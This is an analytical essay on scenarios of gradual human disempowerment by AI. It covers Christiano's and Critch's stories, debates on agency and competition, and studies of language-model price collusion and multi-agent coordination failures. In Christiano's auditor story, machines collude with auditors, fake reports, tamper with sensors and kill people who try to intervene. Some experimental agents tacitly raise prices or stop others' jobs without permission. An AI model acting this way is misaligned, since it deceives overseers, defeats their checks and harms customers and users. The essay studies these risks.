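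The pump company meets this condition, since it starts at 13.4 and can reach at most 10 with no effort on durability. But suppose it wastes 60 of its 100 units and spends 20 each on sales and durability. Its value is then 8.9, and even a system that put everything into sales would raise it to 10. Crude targets can therefore do a lot of good in a wasteful organisation. This may help explain why life has generally improved since the industrial revolution even though people have relied more and more on proxies. It is also a reason to doubt that the improvement will continue once the waste is gone.

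### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because people would have to protect many things they haven't listed. The second is for people to review the state of the world regularly and change the proxy or switch the machine off. In the example, they would tell the software to pursue sales until it reached 50/50, and then stop it.

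The reviews guarantee an improvement only if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment and the machine does not waste resources. If the machine might destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The machine also has to be slow enough for the proxy to remain a good guide between reviews. If the world changes at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$ and people review at intervals of $\delta$, the proxy has to hold up over a distance of $\varepsilon\delta$.

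Suppose the company's software moves 10 units of effort a month from durability to sales. At a review after three months, the split is 50/50, the company's best point. If the software works twice as fast, the split at that review is 80/20, and the entire gain has disappeared. With a yearly review, the slower software would reach 100/0 after eight months and stay there for another four. The correction delay matters here even though the error doesn't compound as it did in the doubling model.

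In the model, people can see everything they care about during a review, but Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't. Neth suggests a more modest rule, which is to stop whenever things are getting worse overall, find a better proxy and try again. People don't need to measure every attribute to follow this rule, but they do need to know whether life is getting better or worse, the machine has to let them switch it off, and a company has to be able to afford the pause.

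More capable machines make this harder. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed goal have been harmless. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid would struggle even to get a change accepted if it acted at random. Preventing the catastrophe by writing a better goal would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

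Marklund and colleagues also found that limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the pump example, software that could move only 30 units of effort would leave the company at its best point. But under competitive pressure, no company wants weaker software than its rivals have. The theorem doesn't assume deception or cooperation between AI systems, but it does assume a single extremely capable system with a goal that nobody changes, which is more than the gradual path requires.

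### How much can an agent take?

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when a person, the principal, pays an agent whose actions and knowledge the principal can't fully observe. The agent can often extract extra pay, called an agency rent, and the principal gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow in proportion to the activity. If people do twice as much through AI and get twice the value, they might also lose twice as much to their agents, but they would still be much better off.

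Hanson knew of no academic literature to support the idea that the losses could leave people worse off than before. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, agents can hide more or coordinate more easily. They haven't found that cleverer agents make the problems worse, and their models usually assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable advisers.

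Other writers pointed out that regents have deposed child monarchs, which economists don't usually count as an agency rent. But this would count against Hanson only if child monarchs were deposed more often than adult rulers.

Christiano replied that he did not expect enormous rents. He thought people would probably become richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from a richer China, unless a conflict broke out, but would have a smaller share of influence over the future. This relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while remaining well off, can follow from quite modest rents. If, for example, AI systems controlled 5 per cent of all wealth and reinvested nearly everything, their holdings might grow by 10 per cent a year while people's holdings grew by 3 per cent. After 45 years, people would be almost four times as rich but would control only half of all wealth.

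The example assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn, although their owners might take it. Hanson accepted that AI systems might one day accumulate most capital, depending on how property worked, but he treated this as a separate and well-known concern. After Christiano clarified his view, it turned out to be closer to Hanson's than it had first appeared.

The economic literature doesn't settle much more than that. A later search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Neither is a safe assumption about the pump company's board in twenty years. But a company that can choose between several equally good AI systems can pick the one that takes the least, so competition might keep rents low.

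### Would the middle stage last?

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman said he thought that a society halfway through Part I would be unstable. If its AI systems were reasonably well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If people had already lost the power to undo such damage, they would lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a lasting mixture of human and AI control only between countries, for example if AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army remained under human control.

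Another commenter replied that roughly aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to improve alignment. People could rely on their help only if they could check it, and if they could, supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. Shulman's route to recovery therefore depends on verification, which means checking that an AI system's output does what people wanted and doesn't just score well on a metric. Economists later studied the cost of this checking.

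In the same discussion, Christiano conceded part of Shulman's point. He expected Part I, the slow loss of control, to be brief in calendar time, with an AI takeover following perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong. He had concentrated on the earlier stage because it was people's last chance to act. He also said that in his median forecast, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

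### Auditors of auditors

In 2021, Christiano wrote a longer story about what happens when people try hard to check their machines. In the story, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected them to be. Critch had just published his account of companies that trade mainly with one another. He and Christiano disagreed about whether aligning each machine would be enough to prevent such outcomes.

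The story begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and automated funds invest on the basis of automated audits. At first, everything makes sense to people, but before long they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, or assess an investment that depends on strange forecasts about the next six months. They start to judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, and American cities survive in elaborate war games.

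Then some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. In one war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look good. These systems predict that people will be unhappy when they find out, but they do it anyway because the penalty comes too late to affect their score.

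People respond sensibly by penalising a system if anyone discovers a fraud months later, replacing false figures with corrected ones, and checking messages against satellite images. They audit the auditors and install cameras to catch anyone who threatens an auditor. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. These measures deal with each known type of fraud, but they also train the machines to avoid only what people will eventually recognise as a problem, because an undetectable problem carries no penalty.

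Meanwhile, the factories mostly make parts for other factories. Chief executives can talk as if they understood their companies, but only because AI assistants write their talking points. People could still shut everything down and investigate, although any country that did this alone would have to accept becoming militarily irrelevant. People are also healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, so it isn't clear what the harm is.

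For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Auditors trained to be sceptical always find dangers they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand, while other auditors always find nothing wrong. Investigators who take a factory apart find many machines they can't understand, and they have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons.

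In the last step, machines insert weaknesses into the sensors, seize data centres and replace the incoming data with permanently good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This step depends on deception and ends in a takeover by force. Christiano did not think the machines were all on the same side, and he left open whether they would explicitly coordinate, but they might all prefer a world in which people stay deceived. A reader asked why no security system would report the plan in return for a reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to be one people couldn't recognise as bad even after someone pointed out the catch.

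Even without the tampering, people in the story have lost most of their control. They can't notice a problem that the reports leave out or decide which alarms deserve a response, and changing course alone would put any country at too great a disadvantage. They reach this point while the sensors still work and life is good. Up to then, the story supports a loss of control without much visible harm, and whether harm follows depends on what the machines do next.

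The earlier part of the story also doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. In later discussions of Part I, some commentators argued that only AI systems that seek power could make it permanent, because otherwise people could put up with the hardship and rebuild what they had given up. Their argument is weaker if going back keeps getting harder, as it did at the pump company, or if every country waits for the others to move first.

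The story also depends on a failure of intent alignment. Christiano said every machine in it was misaligned, because each took actions it could easily tell its users would not want. An aligned watchdog would have explained to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might fail. Another reader asked whether countries could use AI negotiators to agree on a joint halt while they could still shut the factories down. Christiano thought this was feasible and might even be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

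## 2021: companies that trade mainly with one another

Every machine in Christiano's longer story was misaligned. Shortly before Christiano wrote it, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had described a disaster that did not seem to require misaligned machines. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out, although no person, company or machine is mainly responsible. "Multipolar" refers to a world with many powerful AI systems rather than one dominant system. Critch wanted readers to look at the process that connects the systems, because he thought repairing any one of them might not stop the process.

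### The Production Web

Critch's story begins when researchers publish a method that lets software plan and work with ordinary language. Several technology companies use it to build management assistants that study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some conflicts between colleagues. It spreads through almost every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

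The most automated companies respond faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers. This group, called the production web, can run without input from outside companies. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, the human workers at most of these companies have all left with generous retirement packages.

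The web of companies still sells people huge amounts of goods and services at very low prices, unlike the closed loop of mines and steelworks in "Ascended Economy?". But the companies now make deals faster than human-run banks can process them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but they have no paper trail to follow because the payments aren't in ordinary money.

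After a while, even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Eventually people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with humanity's long-term survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are everywhere and well defended. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They slowly use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

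People in the story lose control in stages. Without written records, they can't notice what the economy is doing. Boards can't tell whether it is serving people or just appeasing them, so they have no basis for deciding to change it. Eventually, people depend on the economy so heavily that shutting it down would do too much harm.

The ending in this version relies on machines with the wrong goals, although the companies don't plot against people and share no plan beyond their contracts. Critch writes that each company roughly maximises production in its industry, but that its real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped in the early years of the software boom. He doesn't explain who defends the factories, or why software that works for a board would resist if the board wanted to close one. A loss of control in which people stay alive and well supplied requires far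 fewer assumptions.

### The same result by different routes

Critch called this version 1a and then changed the details. In version 1b, the new software writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Some companies use it to build negotiating software, because they still have to make deals with customers and suppliers. Later, one of these companies develops a program that decides what to build next and gives instructions to the coding software. The web of companies then forms as it did in version 1a.

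In Version 1c, banks and governments have a better chance. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, so the paper trail survives. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how this serves their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and see their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or fall behind. When people ask officials to shut the web down, governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

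An agent-agnostic process tends to produce the same result no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

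Critch thought a process this robust probably has a control loop behind it. A thermostat, for example, is a control loop that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. Competitive pressure could similarly keep an industry automated. If the pump company brings back its human buyers, it must eventually automate again or close, and either way the industry ends up about as automated as before.

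People who focus on the individual systems would try to give each one a strong preference against pushing people aside, while those who focus on the loop would try to reduce competitive pressure or find ways for companies to cooperate. Critch considered both approaches valuable and arguably necessary, though he admitted that nobody had worked out how much competition would be tolerable. He also pointed out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and endorsed a proposal for private regulators that would compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

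One author wrote all three stories to end the same way, so they can illustrate robustness but aren't evidence for it. One commenter objected that a large part of Critch's imagined economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies with a strong market position can stay inefficient for decades, and customers sometimes punish a company for automating. The loop is only as strong as the advantage automation gives, which differs between industries.

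Critch also told a much faster version, in which automated organisations take over most of the economy within about a year. Armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Because this takeover relies on force, it doesn't show whether a gradual handover would end badly without force.

### Would a faithful company act against its owners?

Christiano found the main step in the story mysterious. He agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and invest as much as they can, but he didn't see why it should determine what happens to the proceeds. If a company's software is trying to help its shareholders, the company can still be fully automated, trade with the rest of the web and produce at nearly maximum efficiency. It would pay out the profits, and its shareholders would spend them on whatever they liked. He asked Critch at what point such a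 company would use its resources against its owners.

He pressed this question at two points in the story. First, he asked why the automated chief executive doesn't explain the situation to the directors when they can't tell whether the company is serving people, since it would welcome their help in avoiding a result that nobody wants. Second, he pointed out that the machines still build factories and supply electricity when oxygen runs short. If they cared as much about their owners' wishes, he argued, they would put the same effort into securing air.

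Critch answered with a story in which the automated chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep its decisions close to what they want. The directors then notice that these meetings slow the company down, so they tell the system to make decisions without consulting them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. One obstacle Critch mentioned is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

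In this account, the software obeys its instructions at every step. If it refused to work without the board's approval, it would be disobeying an instruction to work faster.

Critch also argued for treating alignment as a matter of degree rather than something a system either has or lacks, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, but rounding it to 1 first gives 1. A system that gets 9,999 decisions in 10,000 right might therefore be unsafe in an economy involving billions of them. This calculation applies only if every error lasts and makes the next one worse, which may not happen if people or other systems correct most errors.

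Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but thought Critch's automated chief executive was plainly misaligned. It satisfies the board with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, and he considered this exactly the kind of failure that alignment research tries to prevent. A system isn't aligned with someone if it holds their property and won't return it when asked, and they can prevent this only by checking every day.

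Part of this disagreement is about wording. Another participant suggested looking at how much work the check-ins take, which is a more useful test. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly off course, and a board that skips the meetings is mainly to blame. If each check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into building the system, the software has a serious fault.

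One commenter pointed out that companies generally try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. Suppose a shareholder lives next to the pump company's foundry. She may gain a little from a higher share price and lose much more from the smoke. In that case, software that followed instructions to raise the share price would harm her.

### Why the boards might fail to agree

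Critch's argument depends on the boards' bargaining failing, and he gave an example of how this could happen between countries. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business, and its fully automated companies make A more productive. Each stage of the change is too small to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and B allows a similar group to grow so that it can keep up. Critch thought the two groups might then cooperate better than A and B do, because their goals are simple and nearly the same.

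Christiano asked Critch to show how. In his example, American and Chinese companies make the same product. If the American companies shared everything they learned with their Chinese rivals, they would lose money and competition would drive them out. Companies that charged for their knowledge would do better, which would also benefit the United States. So competition seemed to favour companies that look after themselves, which have no reason to sacrifice profit to increase world production. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

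Carl Shulman raised a different objection, that a few governments could force everyone to slow down. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than \$40 trillion a year, and China more than \$14 trillion, in a world economy of about \$130 trillion. These governments already regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they had avoided nuclear war. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that the current path would kill them along with everyone else. Shulman thought that AI systems that reliably tried to help their users would remove most of the risk, but he accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century.

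A commenter imagined honest military AI systems that recommend automatic retaliation because they are bad at predicting how threats escalate. Leaders trust the systems because they have done well at other tasks, and an unintended war begins. Shulman thought that systems powerful enough to receive such authority would probably forecast the danger. The scenario supports Critch's general claim because nobody in it deceives anyone, but the war results from incompetence rather than bad intentions.

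Both sides leave an important step unproved. Critch plausibly explains why boards would lose track of their companies. But he doesn't show why software that obeyed instructions to hurry would ignore a later one to stop, or why rival companies' systems would cooperate against the interests of all their owners. Without at least one of these explanations, his story ends in a loss of control that people could still reverse, with some losses, rather than in extinction.

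Christiano doesn't show that companies will have systems good enough to meet his definition when they start cancelling the meetings. A board under competitive pressure may knowingly buy a system that drifts. He also assumes that owners can act on a warning. If the pump company's software reports that a rival is using up the region's water, the directors still have no power over the rival. A company that serves its shareholders perfectly may also do nothing for people who own no shares, which became a central issue when the dispute over aligned AI resumed in 2025.

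### What slower growth costs

Critch's argument also depends on how much a more careful company or country would lose. Suppose that two blocs of countries start with equally large economies. One drops every check that slows its companies and grows by 25 per cent a year, while the other keeps the checks and grows by 20 per cent. After $t$ years, the slower bloc's share of the total is

$$\frac{1.20^t}{1.20^t + 1.25^t} = \frac{1}{1 + (1.25/1.20)^t}$$

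| Years | Slower bloc's share of the total | Slower bloc's economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 times as large |
| 25 | 26% | 95 times as large |
| 50 | 11.5% | 9,100 times as large |

After fifty years, the slower bloc is richer than any society has ever been, but its rival is almost eight times as large. The slower bloc has been disempowered in relative terms, and whether anything worse follows depends on what the larger bloc does. Christiano thought such competition would mostly cause harm through war, or through a race to claim resources in space without secure property rights. If neither happened, people in the slower bloc could go on living as they liked.

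His main reply was that keeping human values would slow growth by far less than five percentage points. He estimated that if one person saves 95 per cent of their income and everyone else saves 99 per cent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be smaller, because if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold in that time and their share falls by roughly 30 per cent. In the example of the two blocs, a growth gap of a quarter of a percentage point would leave the slower bloc with 47.5 per cent of the total after fifty years.

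The share of output needed to look after people also shrinks as the economy grows. Suppose keeping everyone safe and comfortable takes 10 per cent of the slower bloc's output today, and the amount needed stays the same. If output grows by 20 per cent a year, that share falls to 1.6 per cent after ten years and about 0.1 per cent after twenty-five. Christiano noted that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

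Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values might quickly pull ahead. The table shows roughly how much this matters. If the two blocs grew at different rates for only ten years and equally fast after that, the slower one would keep 40 per cent, which would leave it weaker but not in a hopeless position.

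Keeping people in control may take much more than keeping them comfortable, because the supervision needed grows with the number of decisions, as the pump company's buyers found. The reply therefore works well for food, housing and leisure, but it works for control only if a faithful system needs very few reviews, the same point on which Critch and Christiano disagreed.

### Pricing software and petrol

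Economists have studied a narrower form of the problem, in which software does what each seller wants and customers pay higher prices as a result. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, but no list of which stations used the software.

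They therefore looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these shifted sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. A station with a good manager might both adopt the software and earn more for other reasons, so the economists estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which an individual manager doesn't control.

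Margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not change significantly at adopting stations with no competitor in their postcode. In places with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it and rose by about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents per litre, if both did. The increase began about a year after both had switched, which is consistent with software gradually learning how its rival reacts. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which gave both stations little reason to cut prices because a matched cut wins few customers.

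Later versions found much the same pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, summarised one of them in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version used different signs of adoption, including reactions to oil prices and the weather, and found that about 20 per cent of stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose by roughly 15 per cent on average, and by almost 40 per cent in small markets where every station had adopted. The published study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), confirms that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.

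The evidence is indirect, because the economists inferred who used the software and couldn't see how it worked. They also didn't know whether competing stations shared a supplier, which might have helped them coordinate. German stations must report price changes in real time, so rivals can watch each other more easily than in most industries. Even so, the evidence comes from a real market. Clark and Ershov add that a company that adopts such software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, since authorities look for communication between competitors and there may be none.

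### Language models as sellers

In laboratory experiments, researchers can see what the software was told to do. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing companies over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both companies' past prices but only its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

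In 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, prices rose well above the competitive level. Instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival, and brought the companies close to a monopoly's profit. To find out why, the economists reset some runs and replaced the model's notes with a warning to avoid a price war, and the model then set higher prices. The economists found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

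A merchant might ask a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers and get a refusal that sounds sincere. Fish and colleagues point out that several such merchants could act in good faith and still collectively overcharge their customers. However, their experiment used a simple market with a fixed number of rounds, and real competitors differ from one another in more ways.

Those differences can matter a lot. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with the open model DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changing one feature at a time. "Patient" sellers had instructions to value future profits, while "short-sighted" ones gave most weight to present profits.

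| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Adding a third seller made things worse, but with five sellers, competition nearly restored normal prices. Using models of different capability gave almost no protection, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities could limit data-sharing and encourage companies to use different algorithms. A production web might have thousands of companies but only one or two suppliers of some essential part, so high prices for that part could persist even if most of the web was competitive.

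How a company connects the model to its market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where ordinary learning software usually drives prices down close to cost. Language models that chose a price every round from the full price history kept prices high. Models that chose a range of prices every 25 rounds, using summaries of past results, moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. When the economists mixed the two types, one sometimes set a high price, the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both stayed above cost. An inspector who read only the instructions and tested only the model could therefore miss a setup that keeps prices high.

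These studies support the claim that programs can each serve their own users well and still cause harm collectively. But the harm falls on customers, while the owners get what they asked for. Christiano's question was about companies that hurt their own shareholders, and none of the companies in these studies did. If every company in an economy behaved this way, an owner would gain as a seller and lose as a buyer, and the experiments don't measure which effect would be larger.

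### When the users themselves lose

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to Critch's claim, because the people who suffer in its experiments are the ones the AI agents work for. The experiments used 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource. In some settings, each person had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent called a coordinator acted for everyone. The experiments covered up to five recent models in each setting, normally with 20 runs per scenario.

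In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four people want 288 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) from a budget of 100 million. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64 per cent. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

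Some GPT and Qwen agents did the opposite and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. The group usually got more valuable work done in runs where this happened, though that might not satisfy a researcher whose job was stopped.

Teams also did worse than a coordinator in the other settings. When four programmers shared a limited testing system, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 92 per cent for a coordinator. At a fully booked clinic, agents had to find places for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 57 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 93 per cent. The gap nearly disappeared for this model when all the facts came in one call.

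Personal assistants that arranged a shared meal or trip honoured one person's special request about half as often as a coordinator did. In at least 94 per cent of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models, although Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that these claims caused the poor results.

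Most of these failures look like bad coordination between agents that were trying to help. Nobody took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, or an agent acted on old information. The experiments don't test Critch's control loop, because they included no long rivalry in which careful agents lost out to careless ones. AI systems helped write the scenarios and judged whether agents had consented or made things up. The researchers didn't check those judgements against human ones, but they measured the main results directly from records of what happened.

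The failures were also fairly easy to reduce. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. In the shared-budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed cases and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

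These results favour Christiano's side to the extent that simple changes made helpful agents work well together. But the researchers could instruct every agent and change the platform the agents shared. The pump company's board has no such power over its rivals. A comparable remedy in a competitive market would be a rule that applies to everyone, like the trading pauses that US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash.

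## 2025: institutions that no longer depend on people

A rule that binds every company needs a government willing to write and enforce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that governments could lose this willingness as AI takes over people's work, because they would depend less on the people the rule protects. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Critch had asked what automated companies might do to people. Kulveit and his co-authors asked why companies and governments serve people at all, and built their argument from six claims:

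1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and by supplying work and thought that the systems can't do without.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
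4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A richer company, for example, can buy more influence over the rules it works under.
6. If several systems drift at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

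The word "broadly" allows for a lot of injustice, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that existing institutions are fair. Their point about bad rewards is close to Christiano's argument about proxies. Their newer idea is that people have influence largely because they are useful, and that the economy, the state and culture could all stop depending on them at about the same time. This could happen without a deceptive AI system or a coordinated takeover.

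### Why institutions serve people

Explicit alignment means steering an institution through deliberate acts. Kulveit and colleagues list voting, buying, strikes, boycotts, donations and choosing which industries to work in. Implicit alignment means an institution serves people because it needs their work, taxes or consent. The pump company, for example, might pay for apprenticeships and a clinic because it would otherwise run short of machinists. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the same problem, mentions Silicon Valley firms that do their employees' laundry. The laundry adds little to revenue, but the firms need skilled programmers and compete to keep them.

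The two kinds of alignment overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it hurts a company only if the company needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the customers have money, and most of them earn it by working. Voting depends less directly on usefulness, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as a machinist's. Kulveit and colleagues think that even elected governments rely on people's cooperation to collect taxes and keep order, so votes might also lose some of their power. They add that people tend to overlook implicit alignment because no one has seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test.

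### How much the economy still needs people

Kulveit and colleagues used two figures to show that the economy still consists mainly of people producing things for other people. About 60 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labour, a share they described as remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

By 2026, the labour share looked less stable. In the second quarter it fell to 52.8 per cent, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This series divides workers' pay in one part of the economy by the value of that part's output, so it is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent, as the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) explains. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new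 low* (2026) puts the same series at 66.2 per cent in late 1960. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). On another measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of all US income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

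AI can't explain most of this decline. In the series Phillips reported, the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least nine of the thirteen percentage points lost since 1960 disappeared well before companies could buy today's AI systems. The economist Gregory Daco also thinks recent US productivity gains predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*.

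The labour share also measures what workers receive rather than how much they are needed. If the pump company's machinists stayed at home, production would stop whether they received 60 or 50 per cent of the company's income. Wages can even rise while people are becoming replaceable. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a scenario, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow at first because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. Drago and Laine describe another of the simulations, in which automation stalls before it is complete and wages fall sharply but later recover. A pay rise is therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

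### Four pressures to automate

Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to move decisions from people to AI. One is competitive pressure, which already drove Critch's story.

Another is that AI is much easier to scale than human expertise. The pump company needs years to train a good buyer, and she works eight hours a day in one place. Once it has software that buys equally well, it can run a hundred copies for the price of the computing power, at any hour and in every country where it has suppliers. This gives investors a reason to fund companies that can grow without hiring.

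Laws and taxes can push the same way. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety and pay social security contributions, while using AI systems brings few comparable costs. Suppose the company pays a buyer \$50,000 and another \$10,000 in contributions. Replacing her with software that does the same work for \$55,000 saves the company \$5,000, even though the software costs more than her wage. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, points out that governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital, and that they treat these models as capital even when the models do a worker's job. This pressure is probably the easiest to remove, because a legislature could change the tax rates.

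The last pressure comes from expectations. If a board thinks software will replace its buyers in five years, it has little reason to start a four-year training programme, and young people have little reason to apply for one. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It can make the forecast come true, because by the fifth year the company has too few trained buyers to do without the software.

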